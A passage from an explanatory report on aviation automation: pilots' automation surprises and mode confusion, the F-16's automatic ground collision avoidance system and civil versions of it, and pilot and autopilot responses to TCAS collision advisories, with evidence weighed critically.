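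Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. Model checking of this sort also misses problems that arise because a pilot is overloaded or recalls the wrong mental model. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that the early analyses, including Rushby's, were retrospective and drew on experience from simulated flights. Finding an unknown problem in a new design is harder, partly because someone has to guess what pilots will believe. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, say that people are much harder to model than machines. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with simulation to find surprises early in the design process.

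Rushby's guess about pilots' beliefs was probably reasonable. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots a questionnaire describing events in which automation that was working correctly had surprised a crew, and asked what had happened. In one event, controllers assigned a lower altitude just as the autopilot began to capture the old one. The pilot dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing without levelling off.

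Of the 89 pilots who gave usable answers about this event, 49% offered only acceptable explanations and 42% offered none. The share giving only acceptable explanations was 83% for an aircraft overshooting the approach path after a sharp turn, a mistake that pilots can also make when flying by hand. It was only 21% for a descent planned by the flight management computer, because the calculations are hidden from the crew.

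The captains averaged about 10,900 flying hours and the first officers about 2,400. The captains rated the flight management system as more understandable, but they were not measurably better at explaining what it had done.

### How often surprises happen

Most automation surprises do no harm. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one per hundred flights, given the median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, and only one damaged an aircraft. They estimated that a pilot has an event worth reporting once every one to three years.

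Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex autopilot modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The link with experience seems to conflict with the questionnaire, but experienced pilots may learn to avoid awkward situations without being able to explain them. Since the pilots volunteered and relied on memory, the figure of three a year is approximate.

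In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the US Aviation Safety Reporting System for airline reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise. In 64% of these, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Only ten reports described the surprise itself as an unexpected mode change. That probably understates the role of modes, because if a crew missed a mode change and noticed a problem only when the aircraft left its path, the surprise would have been counted as a path deviation.

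More than half of the surprises (55%) came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions. Another 13% came in cruise. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, also found that mode confusion was most common in the final stages of flight. The pilots they studied had the most trouble with the modes that manage the aircraft's vertical path.

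Trippe and Mauro identified what triggered the surprise in 213 reports. Of these, 66% involved an error by the pilots in operating the automation. But in about half of those cases the pilots were trying to comply with an air traffic control instruction, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. The autopilot or another technical system was apparently responsible in 24% of the 213. The reports rarely included what maintenance staff found afterwards, so some of these supposed faults may have been misunderstandings.

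Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the crew, or at the same time, in 20% of the American reports, while no Dutch pilot mentioned a controller. The two groups of events are not comparable, because a pilot has more reason to file a report after a controller has pointed out a deviation, whereas the Dutch pilots were surveyed about their most recent surprise, however trivial.

Crews have more difficulty when something has failed. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago (2025) analysed final accident and incident investigation reports from 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer aircraft responded appropriately more often. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved compared with a study of the 1990s, but responses to autopilot, instrument and navigation system failures were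 poor in both periods.

Alert messages may explain part of the difference. Crews responded better when a message on their display was the first sign of a hydraulic or electrical failure, but messages made little difference when the autopilot or instruments failed. Perez Gago connects this with the complexity of these systems, which makes it hard for a crew to understand a failure and predict what will happen next, especially when several failures occur at once. These findings are correlations, and they come from events serious enough for an official investigation, so they do not give the success rate for ordinary failures.

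Du and colleagues (2025) used accident databases to build a Bayesian network, a diagram that links possible causes by conditional probabilities. They argue that unexpected behaviour by the automation sharply raises a pilot's workload, which may lead to further surprises. They propose modelling how pilots and automation interact, to improve pilots' awareness, and using "human-centered artificial intelligence" to design the systems. But a network based only on accidents cannot show how likely a given surprise is to cause an accident.

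### Poor monitoring or failed sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that it results from a lapse in monitoring. Because the automation works well for a long time, the pilot continues to trust it and gradually checks it less. When it eventually does something unwanted, the pilot misses the signs.

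Rankin and colleagues attribute surprise to a breakdown in sensemaking, the continuous effort to fit what one observes to what one expects. As in Landman's model, even attentive pilots can overlook a cue that does not fit their current understanding of the situation. Rankin and colleagues therefore object to the common claim that a crew "lost" situation awareness, because it suggests inattention and leaves out how expectations guide what people look for. They interviewed 20 pilots about 48 surprises, and used the interviews to form hypotheses but drew no statistical conclusions.

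De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and compared them with the pilots' answers.

| Question | Prediction if monitoring lapsed | Prediction if sensemaking failed | Answers in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who noticed the problem? | A colleague or a warning system | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% credited a warning system and 5% a colleague |
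| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong input and 19% a lack of system knowledge |

They concluded that sensemaking fitted better on all three questions, but their statistical tests show only that the pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the options. They did not test which explanation predicts the answers better.

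The trust result has another possible explanation. A pilot who has three surprises a year has probably had dozens, so the latest may not change the pilot's trust, which already reflects the earlier ones. Even an inattentive pilot may be the first to notice the problem, only later than an attentive one would. The paper acknowledges that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem themselves, and that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how closely they monitor it.

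De Boer and Dekker's result on causes depends heavily on how they interpret the 63% of pilots who named a malfunction. They count these answers as evidence that the pilots misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. Many of these pilots probably did misunderstand it, but Trippe and Mauro's figure of 24% suggests that some encountered a real fault.

The percentages are also hard to compare because they have different bases. De Boer and Dekker report that excessive trust or complacency accounted for only 38 of the 315 reasons given (12%), whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of the surprises, excessive trust comes to 21%, which is not clearly lower than the figure for lack of knowledge. People also have trouble noticing their own complacency.

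The questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues is better evidence that gaps in knowledge matter, because the pilots had nothing to fly or monitor and about half still could not fully explain the altitude capture. Poor monitoring may also be a cause. The two can work together, since a pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to keep checking it. Several studies have found that pilots look at an indication without registering it, but De Boer and Dekker concede that either poor monitoring or a gap in knowledge can explain this.

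### Choosing a remedy

If the main problem is monitoring, airlines should train pilots to check the automation even when it has worked for years, and use colleagues and alarms to catch what they miss. If it is sensemaking, pilots need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, and designers need to make the automation easier to understand. De Boer and Dekker favour the second approach. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) applied it to an accident whose crew had no appropriate training or written guidance and were unlikely to have met the problem before, so it would be unfair to call them complacent. The crew of the first 737 MAX to crash were in a similar position, because Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

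Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, divides the problem differently, into inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that each needs its own remedy. To improve pilots' mental models, he and his colleagues recommend teaching four things about every mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. The fourth would have helped the MD-88 captain most. To improve the information pilots get, Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show the path the aircraft will fly. On such a display, a line continuing upwards past 5,000 feet would have been easier for the captain to notice than a blank window.

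However, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an expert group, concluded that training alone had not been able to eliminate errors with flight management systems. Because so many of the pilots' errors followed an instruction from air traffic control, Trippe and Mauro also suggest redesigning arrival and approach procedures so that crews have to reprogram the aircraft less often at busy times.

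## Automatic ground collision avoidance: when the aircraft pulls up by itself

Better displays help only a pilot who is awake and looking at them. A hard turn can drain enough blood from a fighter pilot's head to make the pilot faint, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. If nobody corrects the flight path, an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such collisions account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has put them at roughly half of all F-16 losses.

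Auto-GCAS takes the controls shortly before such a collision, pulls the aircraft up and hands it back.

### From position to pull-up

The system needs only sensors that the F-16 already has. An inertial navigation system calculates the aircraft's position from measured accelerations, and the software places that position on a stored map of terrain heights.

The software then calculates an escape path, which is the path the aircraft would follow if the automatic recovery began now, rather than if nobody touched the controls. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), by the project's NASA manager, Skoog, divides the calculation into three phases. In the first, a short delay, the aircraft continues its current motion. In the second, a model of the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The third is a straight climb. The prediction allows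 for the aircraft's weight, external load and available thrust, which affect how well it can recover.

The software scans part of the map to find what lies under that path, and the shape of the scanned area depends on how the aircraft is manoeuvring. It groups the heights into bands by distance and keeps the highest in each band, which produces a single side-on outline of the terrain. This is cautious, but it may treat a peak slightly off the actual path as an obstacle.

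The software compares the escape path with the outline many times during a flight, adding a buffer for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction. The pilot notices nothing while the path clears the outline. When the two touch, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain. The pilot then regains control. During the recovery, the pilot can stop the system with the paddle switch or by pushing hard on the stick. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery without waiting until the aircraft is close to the ground.

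### Why it acts so late

Pilots had learned to ignore excessive ground warnings. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) described this as the main limitation of the technology at the time. Engineers therefore needed to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it unnecessary.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight study in which pilots flew towards terrain under varied conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous work had measured the margin as height above the ground, but these researchers measured it in time, which already accounts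 for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance.

Pilots consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just miss the ground. To stay within that limit, the pull-up has to be aggressive, because a gentle one must begin earlier.

Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond to a warning and begin a proper recovery. A warning that leaves enough time must therefore come at least 2 seconds before the last moment to recover, which is too early by the 1.5-second standard. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a ground warning system that never gives nuisance warnings. An automatic recovery does not have to wait for the pilot to react, so it can start less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment.

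This is the strongest argument for taking control away from the pilot. By the time the system acts, a pilot who has not started to react is almost certainly too late, and a surprised pilot, like those in Landman's stall experiment, would react even later. The argument is weaker for a pilot who has already begun to pull up with little margin, because that pilot might have cleared the ground unaided and will feel the system pulling up too.

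Acting late also leaves only 1.5 seconds to cover the combined errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery. If those errors add up to more than that, the system will either interrupt a pilot who had time to spare or start a recovery that fails.

### Avoiding the ground comes third

The engineers ranked three requirements, and avoiding a collision was the last of them.

| Priority | Requirement | What it means in practice |
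|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that this will not make matters worse |
| 2 | Do not impede the mission | No activations during normal flying, including deliberate low flying |
| 3 | Avoid collisions | Recover the aircraft whenever the first two requirements allow it |

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives a practical reason for this order, which is that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering and then lose its protection. Unwanted pull-ups could also create a new danger by distracting or disorienting the pilot.

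The first requirement is why the software has integrity checks, which are meant to prevent a recovery based on bad data. The second limits the size of the buffers, because a bigger buffer would catch more doubtful cases but also override more pilots who were flying low on purpose. To reduce those unwanted pull-ups, the engineers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions. Niedober and colleagues report tests indicating that the system would prevent 98% of collisions.

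Testing such a system involves flying an aircraft toward a mountain. Skoog's team simulated every run first, then flew it with at least 4 seconds of reaction time. They repeated some runs with 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping when the crew reached their comfort limit. The tests included vertical dives and inverted flight. The team flew more than 141 hours and executed over 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. An engineer on the last flight saw the aircraft fly low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation.

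The technology had been in development for about 25 years by then. The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, and worked in only part of the flight envelope. The system gained terrain maps in the early 1990s. In 1995, according to Skoog, it saved the aircraft it was being tested on. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for the work, and Sweden joined as a partner.

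Interest in Auto-GCAS revived in 2003, when the US defence secretary told the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite the warning systems added over the years. It concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

The system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. By August 2016 the Air Force credited it with saving four pilots. AFRL later reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's count is the highest, with Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* listing 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой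 предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a news report on Israel's plan to fit the system to its F-16s.

The best-known Auto-GCAS save took place over the south-western United States on 5 May 2016. A foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho began a hard turn while watching his instructor's aircraft. His vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, which gave him some warning, but this time he lost consciousness without it. He woke to hear his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeating "recover". He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground approaching fast and started to pull up, but Auto-GCAS had already activated.

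O'Sullivan saw the aircraft pull out but could not tell who or what was flying it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, quotes him as saying they worked it out only after the flight, from the recording of the head-up display. The display projects flight data onto a glass screen in front of the pilot.

A recording like this can show that the system activated and when the pilot joined in, but not what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin acknowledges that Ocho added to the pull-up himself, so he might conceivably have recovered alone. But the system starts so late that he had very little time left, and he spent about a second of it confused. In other saves too, the aircraft would probably have crashed unless the pilot was already reacting when the system activated, so pilots who needed no help are unlikely to have greatly inflated the count of aircraft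 saved.

The count of lives saved is less certain because it includes everyone on board, and some of them might have ejected. Skoog's 2009 projection for the F-16, F-22 and F-35 allowed for this or something similar, forecasting 81 aircraft saved but only 62 lives. At that ratio, saving 12 aircraft would mean saving about 9 lives. The true number could be higher, because an unconscious pilot cannot eject and a disoriented one may not see a need to.

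A count of saves also omits the failures. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study sponsored by the FAA, use a measure that includes them, borrowed from midair collision avoidance:

*risk ratio* = *collisions with the system* / *collisions without it*

The numerator includes collisions the system isn't designed to prevent (for instance, when lowered landing gear has disabled it), collisions it fails to prevent despite activating, and collisions it causes. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall.

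Suppose all 12 saves were genuine and Auto-GCAS caused no crashes. If equipped F-16s had also hit the ground three times, the ratio would be 3/15, or 0.2. If they had hit the ground 12 times, it would be 12/24, or 0.5. The system would have been worth having in both cases, but it would have performed very differently despite the same number of saves.

Accident rates per flight hour before and after 2014 would be better evidence. LeClair and colleagues write that ground collisions fell significantly among military fighters, but they give no figures. *F-16 Reference*, a page on an enthusiasts' site, puts the Air Force's losses to ground collision in the 1990s at four or five aircraft a year. That figure can't be compared with the twelve saves in twelve years, or one a year, because it covers the whole Air Force and neither number is adjusted for flight hours.

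Pilots might also take more risks because the system is there. Niedober and colleagues, writing before it entered service, listed misuse by operational pilots among the questions for a later field study. Subtle changes are plausible, such as flying a little lower or checking the altitude less often, even though a pilot has little reason to rely on a recovery that begins a second or so before it would be too late. A count of saves would not reveal such changes. If pilots became more careless, the count would go up because the system would have more aircraft to save.

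### Crashes that continued

Ground collisions continued in and after 2014. On 1 December 2014, an F-16 pilot returning to base at night in the Middle East unintentionally descended from 3,000 feet above sea level until he hit the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the descent took 32 seconds, and he tried to stop it only in the last second. In December 2020, another F-16 pilot became disoriented in cloud over Michigan. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) estimates that the aircraft pointed straight down and reached 600 knots before it crashed. Its satellite navigation had been failing, and the pilot's fixation on something other than flying contributed to the crash.

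Both men died in the kind of accident that Auto-GCAS is designed to prevent. However, neither report's summary mentions the system, so the crashes should not be counted as its failures without evidence that it was installed and active.

An F-16 crashed in South Korea in May 2023 after losing part of its electrical power in cloud, 11 seconds after take-off. Essential systems, including the inertial navigation system and Auto-GCAS, failed within 30 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The pilot's instruments showed a false horizon with no sign that anything was wrong. He became disoriented, descended almost to the ground and ejected successfully at 710 feet, according to the U.S. Air Force.

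The fault that endangered the pilot also left Auto-GCAS unable to help him, because the system needs reliable data on the aircraft's position and orientation. Under the rule of doing no harm, it is right to shut down when navigation data are bad, since a "recovery" based on a false horizon might roll the aircraft towards the ground. But this means the system offers least help to pilots whose instruments have failed, who are among those most likely to become disoriented.

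### Other fighters, small aircraft and airliners

The F-16 was a convenient place to start because a computer already controlled its flight surfaces, so engineers could add most of the system as software. Older F-16s with analogue flight computers needed new digital cards first. The F-35 received its version in 2019, and the office that manages the aircraft expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. In September 2026 the US Navy was preparing to install Auto-GCAS on two more types of jet, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

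Airliners already carry terrain maps for their warning systems. The harder problem is that they cannot pull up like a fighter. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed *v*, and then pulls a constant load factor *n*, the height it loses before levelling off is roughly

*h* = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula ignores changes in speed and the time needed to roll upright. In a 30-degree dive at 390 knots, a 5 g pull-up takes about 440 feet. At 2 g it takes about 1,680 feet, so it has to start nearly 4 seconds earlier. Certified civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g. A pilot flying by hand may pull harder than that, and would then regard the automatic recovery as premature.

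A fighter also has the thrust to climb over most obstacles, so Auto-GCAS on the F-16 needs only one escape maneuver, which is to roll wings level and pull up. A heavy or weakly powered aircraft may be unable to out-climb a ridge and have to turn away from it. Two US Air Force theses, Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* and *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019), tested versions that compare several escape paths. A system that can choose between climbing and turning can delay taking control until the last usable path is about to be lost, which partly makes up for the aircraft's weaker pull-up.

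LeClair and colleagues found the same in a small civil aircraft, where having several escape options reduced the g-load needed to escape. Their test aircraft combined NASA software with an ordinary commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. In 53 flights, it avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and produced few nuisance activations, even at 500 feet above the ground. The team also found critical deficiencies in the software. The flights totalled only 61 hours, far too few to confirm that the system meets their proposed goal of one nuisance activation per thousand hours of cruising flight. They recommend large numbers of randomised simulations to find the rarer and more dangerous faults.

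Those faults matter more in civil flying. LeClair and colleagues cite the 737 MAX to show that preventing some crashes is not enough if a system can cause others. They would allow the system's activations to create a collision risk at most once per 10,000 flight hours near airports and once per 100,000 en route. They keep the collision software separate from the autopilot's own limits, so that even a badly wrong command produces only a normal rate of movement. The pilot must also be able to disconnect the system immediately.

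Their design gives up part of the F-16's justification for taking control, because it can act while an alert pilot could still recover. They consider it acceptable to act 4 to 10 seconds before the last possible moment for a disoriented civilian pilot. They point out that even highly trained test pilots face a higher risk once the margin falls below 4 seconds, and that FAA guidance allows a pilot about 5 seconds to respond to a TCAS resolution advisory. Existing terrain warnings leave a margin of 4 to 9 seconds or more in a descent of 2,000 feet per minute.

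Landing poses a further problem because every flight ends with a deliberate descent to the ground. LeClair and colleagues suggest strongly suppressing activations near airports, which would reduce false pull-ups but also reduce protection there. Existing rules are another obstacle. On one light aircraft, the pilot may not use the autopilot below 800 feet, except on approach, where the limit is 200 feet. An automatic recovery would have to work below those heights, so it would need an exemption.

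For these reasons the roadmap begins with single-engined aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds and leaves airliners until later. An airliner version still appears to be only a proposal. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* argues that it deserves serious consideration and reports that engineers see no reason why it could not work. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) points out that most published designs depend on predicting trajectories, which takes a lot of computing power, and looks for other ways to avoid nuisance activations.

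## Midair collision warnings: pilots' responses compared with the autopilot's

Many airliners can automatically steer clear of another aircraft, though none in service automatically pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a pilot can fly the instruction by hand, and on newer Airbuses the autopilot can fly it instead. Because the instruction is the same, the two responses can be compared almost directly. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the outcomes, so the evidence comes from radar recordings, computer simulations, one simulator study and Airbus's own figures.

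### From closing time to a climb or descent

TCAS works without controllers or ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that answer radar, and calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. The reply also gives the aircraft's altitude. The basic measure of danger is a time:

*time to closest approach* ≈ *distance* / *closing speed*

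Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds. A minimum distance also triggers a warning, because one based on time alone would come too late for aircraft that converge very slowly.

A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, and prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, distinguishes corrective advisories, which require a change of flight path, from preventive ones, which only rule out certain changes.

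If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first to select a direction transmits it, and the other selects the opposite one. TCAS then reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

The calculation depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from the European air traffic research programme, specifies a pilot who starts to respond 5 seconds after the first corrective advisory, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory gets stronger or reverses, the assumed delay is 2.5 seconds and the acceleration is 0.35 g.

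From level flight, reaching 1,500 feet per minute takes about 3 seconds. An aircraft that has reached that rate has therefore gained roughly this much height *t* seconds after the advisory:

*h* = 25 × (*t* − 6.6) feet

After 25 seconds, following the warning has moved the aircraft 460 feet above or below its original path. Starting two seconds late reduces that distance by 50 feet, and a pilot who does not respond gains none of it.

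### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

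The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but that gives no protection if one crew does the opposite of its advisory. Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) attributes crews' inconsistent reactions to the lack of a clear, shared procedure. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities decided that TCAS would take precedence over controllers. According to OPSGROUP, a network for flight crews and operators, a crew may now disregard an advisory only if a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

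TCAS could have reversed its advisories once the Tupolev went the wrong way, but it did not. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, lists late or missing reversals as a known safety issue. Engineers had developed a correction in 2000, but it reached aircraft only with a later version of the software.

### How pilots respond to advisories

The most detailed figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. For EUROCONTROL, they analysed twelve months of radar recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. The first advisory lasted at least 8 seconds in 1,176 cases. They could not assess compliance in 144 of these, where the advisory only required pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages omit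 the speed limits.

They scored the rest in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with a fixed target. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) counts a Climb advisory as followed if the aircraft climbs at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute. A slower climb is classed as too weak, a faster one as excessive, and any descent as opposite. Method B allows for 5 seconds of reaction time and an acceleration of 0.25 g, and checks whether the aircraft is changing its vertical speed as it should by then.

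| Response | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Advisories scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

Based on the 34% figure, OPSGROUP and the controllers' federation IFATCA both reported that about a third of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That is very probably a misreading. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when a Climb advisory comes, and the pilot responds exactly as the designers assume. After 8 seconds the aircraft is still descending slowly, so Method A scores the response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" cases they investigated were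 aircraft climbing or descending fast that levelled off late. Method B's 1% is a better estimate of how many pilots flew the wrong way.

Even by Method B, pilots failed to fully follow nearly half of the advisories. Most of these cases were less alarming than they sound, because 65% of all the advisories were instructions to level off, typically when the aircraft was about to do so anyway, 1,000 feet from the other one. Pilots did worse on the 270 Climb and Descend advisories, which are a harder test. After 8 seconds, by Method B, they had followed 31% of these, responded too weakly to 39%, not responded to 23%, responded in the opposite direction to 3%, and responded excessively to another 3%.

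Pilots responded poorly at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where a common explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that they will miss it. Above 29,000 feet, 50 of 68 responses to Climb and Descend advisories were too weak by Method A. By Method B, airline crews followed 59% of all advisories and business jet crews only 40%.

The radar data update only every 4 seconds, which is coarse for timing a response that should begin within 5 seconds, and they don't show why pilots responded as they did. Recordings made on the aircraft would be more precise. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add measures based on Method B to its flight data programme in 2025.

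Poor responses seem to bring aircraft closer together. Michalski and Drozdowski examined Climb and Descend encounters in which aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft whose pilots followed the advisory missed by an average of about 460 feet vertically, compared with about 280 feet for aircraft whose pilots did not respond. The smallest gap was 24 feet. However, these averages come from only 7 and 26 aircraft, respectively. The selection also excludes encounters that ended with more than 1,000 feet of vertical separation, and therefore the most successful responses.

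Besides automation, clearer instructions and better training could improve pilots' responses. The SIRE+ Project's *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (2007) dealt with pilots who responded the wrong way to the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The project proposed replacing the four versions of this instruction with a single "Level off, level off", which TCAS now uses. *TCAS RA Survey*, which summarizes a survey of pilots, reports that training covers crossing advisories, which take an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

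### What the Airbus autopilot does

Under the standard procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot when the advisory sounds and flies by hand to bring the vertical speed needle into a green band on the display. The pilot may therefore have to start flying by hand while startled. Airbus developed the AP/FD TCAS function to avoid this. AP stands for autopilot and FD for flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot how to move the controls.

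In the sequence described in Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms the function and a resolution advisory engages it. If the autopilot is on, it flies the aircraft to a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band, so that the crew can easily see it is complying. Once the danger has passed, it heads back towards the altitude the crew had selected. If the autopilot is off, the pilot follows the flight director bars. Botargues' *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode* adds that the bars reappear automatically if the crew had switched them off. The pilot can go back to the standard procedure at any time.

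AP/FD TCAS is much less intrusive than Auto-GCAS because it moves the controls only when the pilot has already engaged the autopilot. Airbus wanted to prevent pilots from reacting too slowly, too strongly or in the wrong direction, and to spare passengers injuries from violent manoeuvres. All A350s and A380s have the function. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family also had it by September 2021.

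In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, but a crew too startled to act would also leave it on. In that case the function would still have worked as intended, but the figure would be weak evidence of trust. Airbus does not give the number of advisories or how far apart the aircraft passed.

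The radar study cannot fill this gap because it did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it. Under Method B, A320-family crews followed 61% of advisories, and Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 crews followed 54%. For Climb and Descend advisories alone, the A320-family crews followed 29% and the 737 crews 36%, but the samples are small.

### Where the benefit comes from

The best estimate of the effect on collisions comes from a 2011 simulation, reported in SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*. Researchers ran a large set of modelled European encounters with different kinds of response, assuming that 20% of pilots flying by hand ignore their advisories. They again measured the risk ratio, this time comparing the risk of a near collision with and without TCAS.

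| Response | Share ignoring the advisory | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, with realistic delays and accelerations | 20% | 0.33 |
| By hand, exactly as the designers assume | 20% | 0.32 |
| Autopilot on every aircraft, 4 s delay and 0.25 g | 20% | 0.31 |
| Autopilot on every aircraft, 4 s delay and 0.25 g | None | 0.13 |

Almost all of the improvement came from assuming that crews who would have ignored an advisory would let the autopilot follow it, and little came from the autopilot's better flying. This is consistent with the climb figures, since starting a climb late reduces the altitude gained by tens of feet, while not responding reduces it by hundreds. A slow autopilot made the results worse. With a 7-second delay and 20% of crews still ignoring the advisory, the ratio rose to 0.39, because a strengthened or reversed advisory needs a faster response than the first one.

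The case for automation therefore depends on how many crews switch it off. The Airbus figure of 91% lies between the two assumptions. If the remaining 9% had all ignored the advisory, linear interpolation would put the ratio at about 0.21. The true ratio would probably be lower, since many of those crews may have disconnected the autopilot to fly the advisory by hand.

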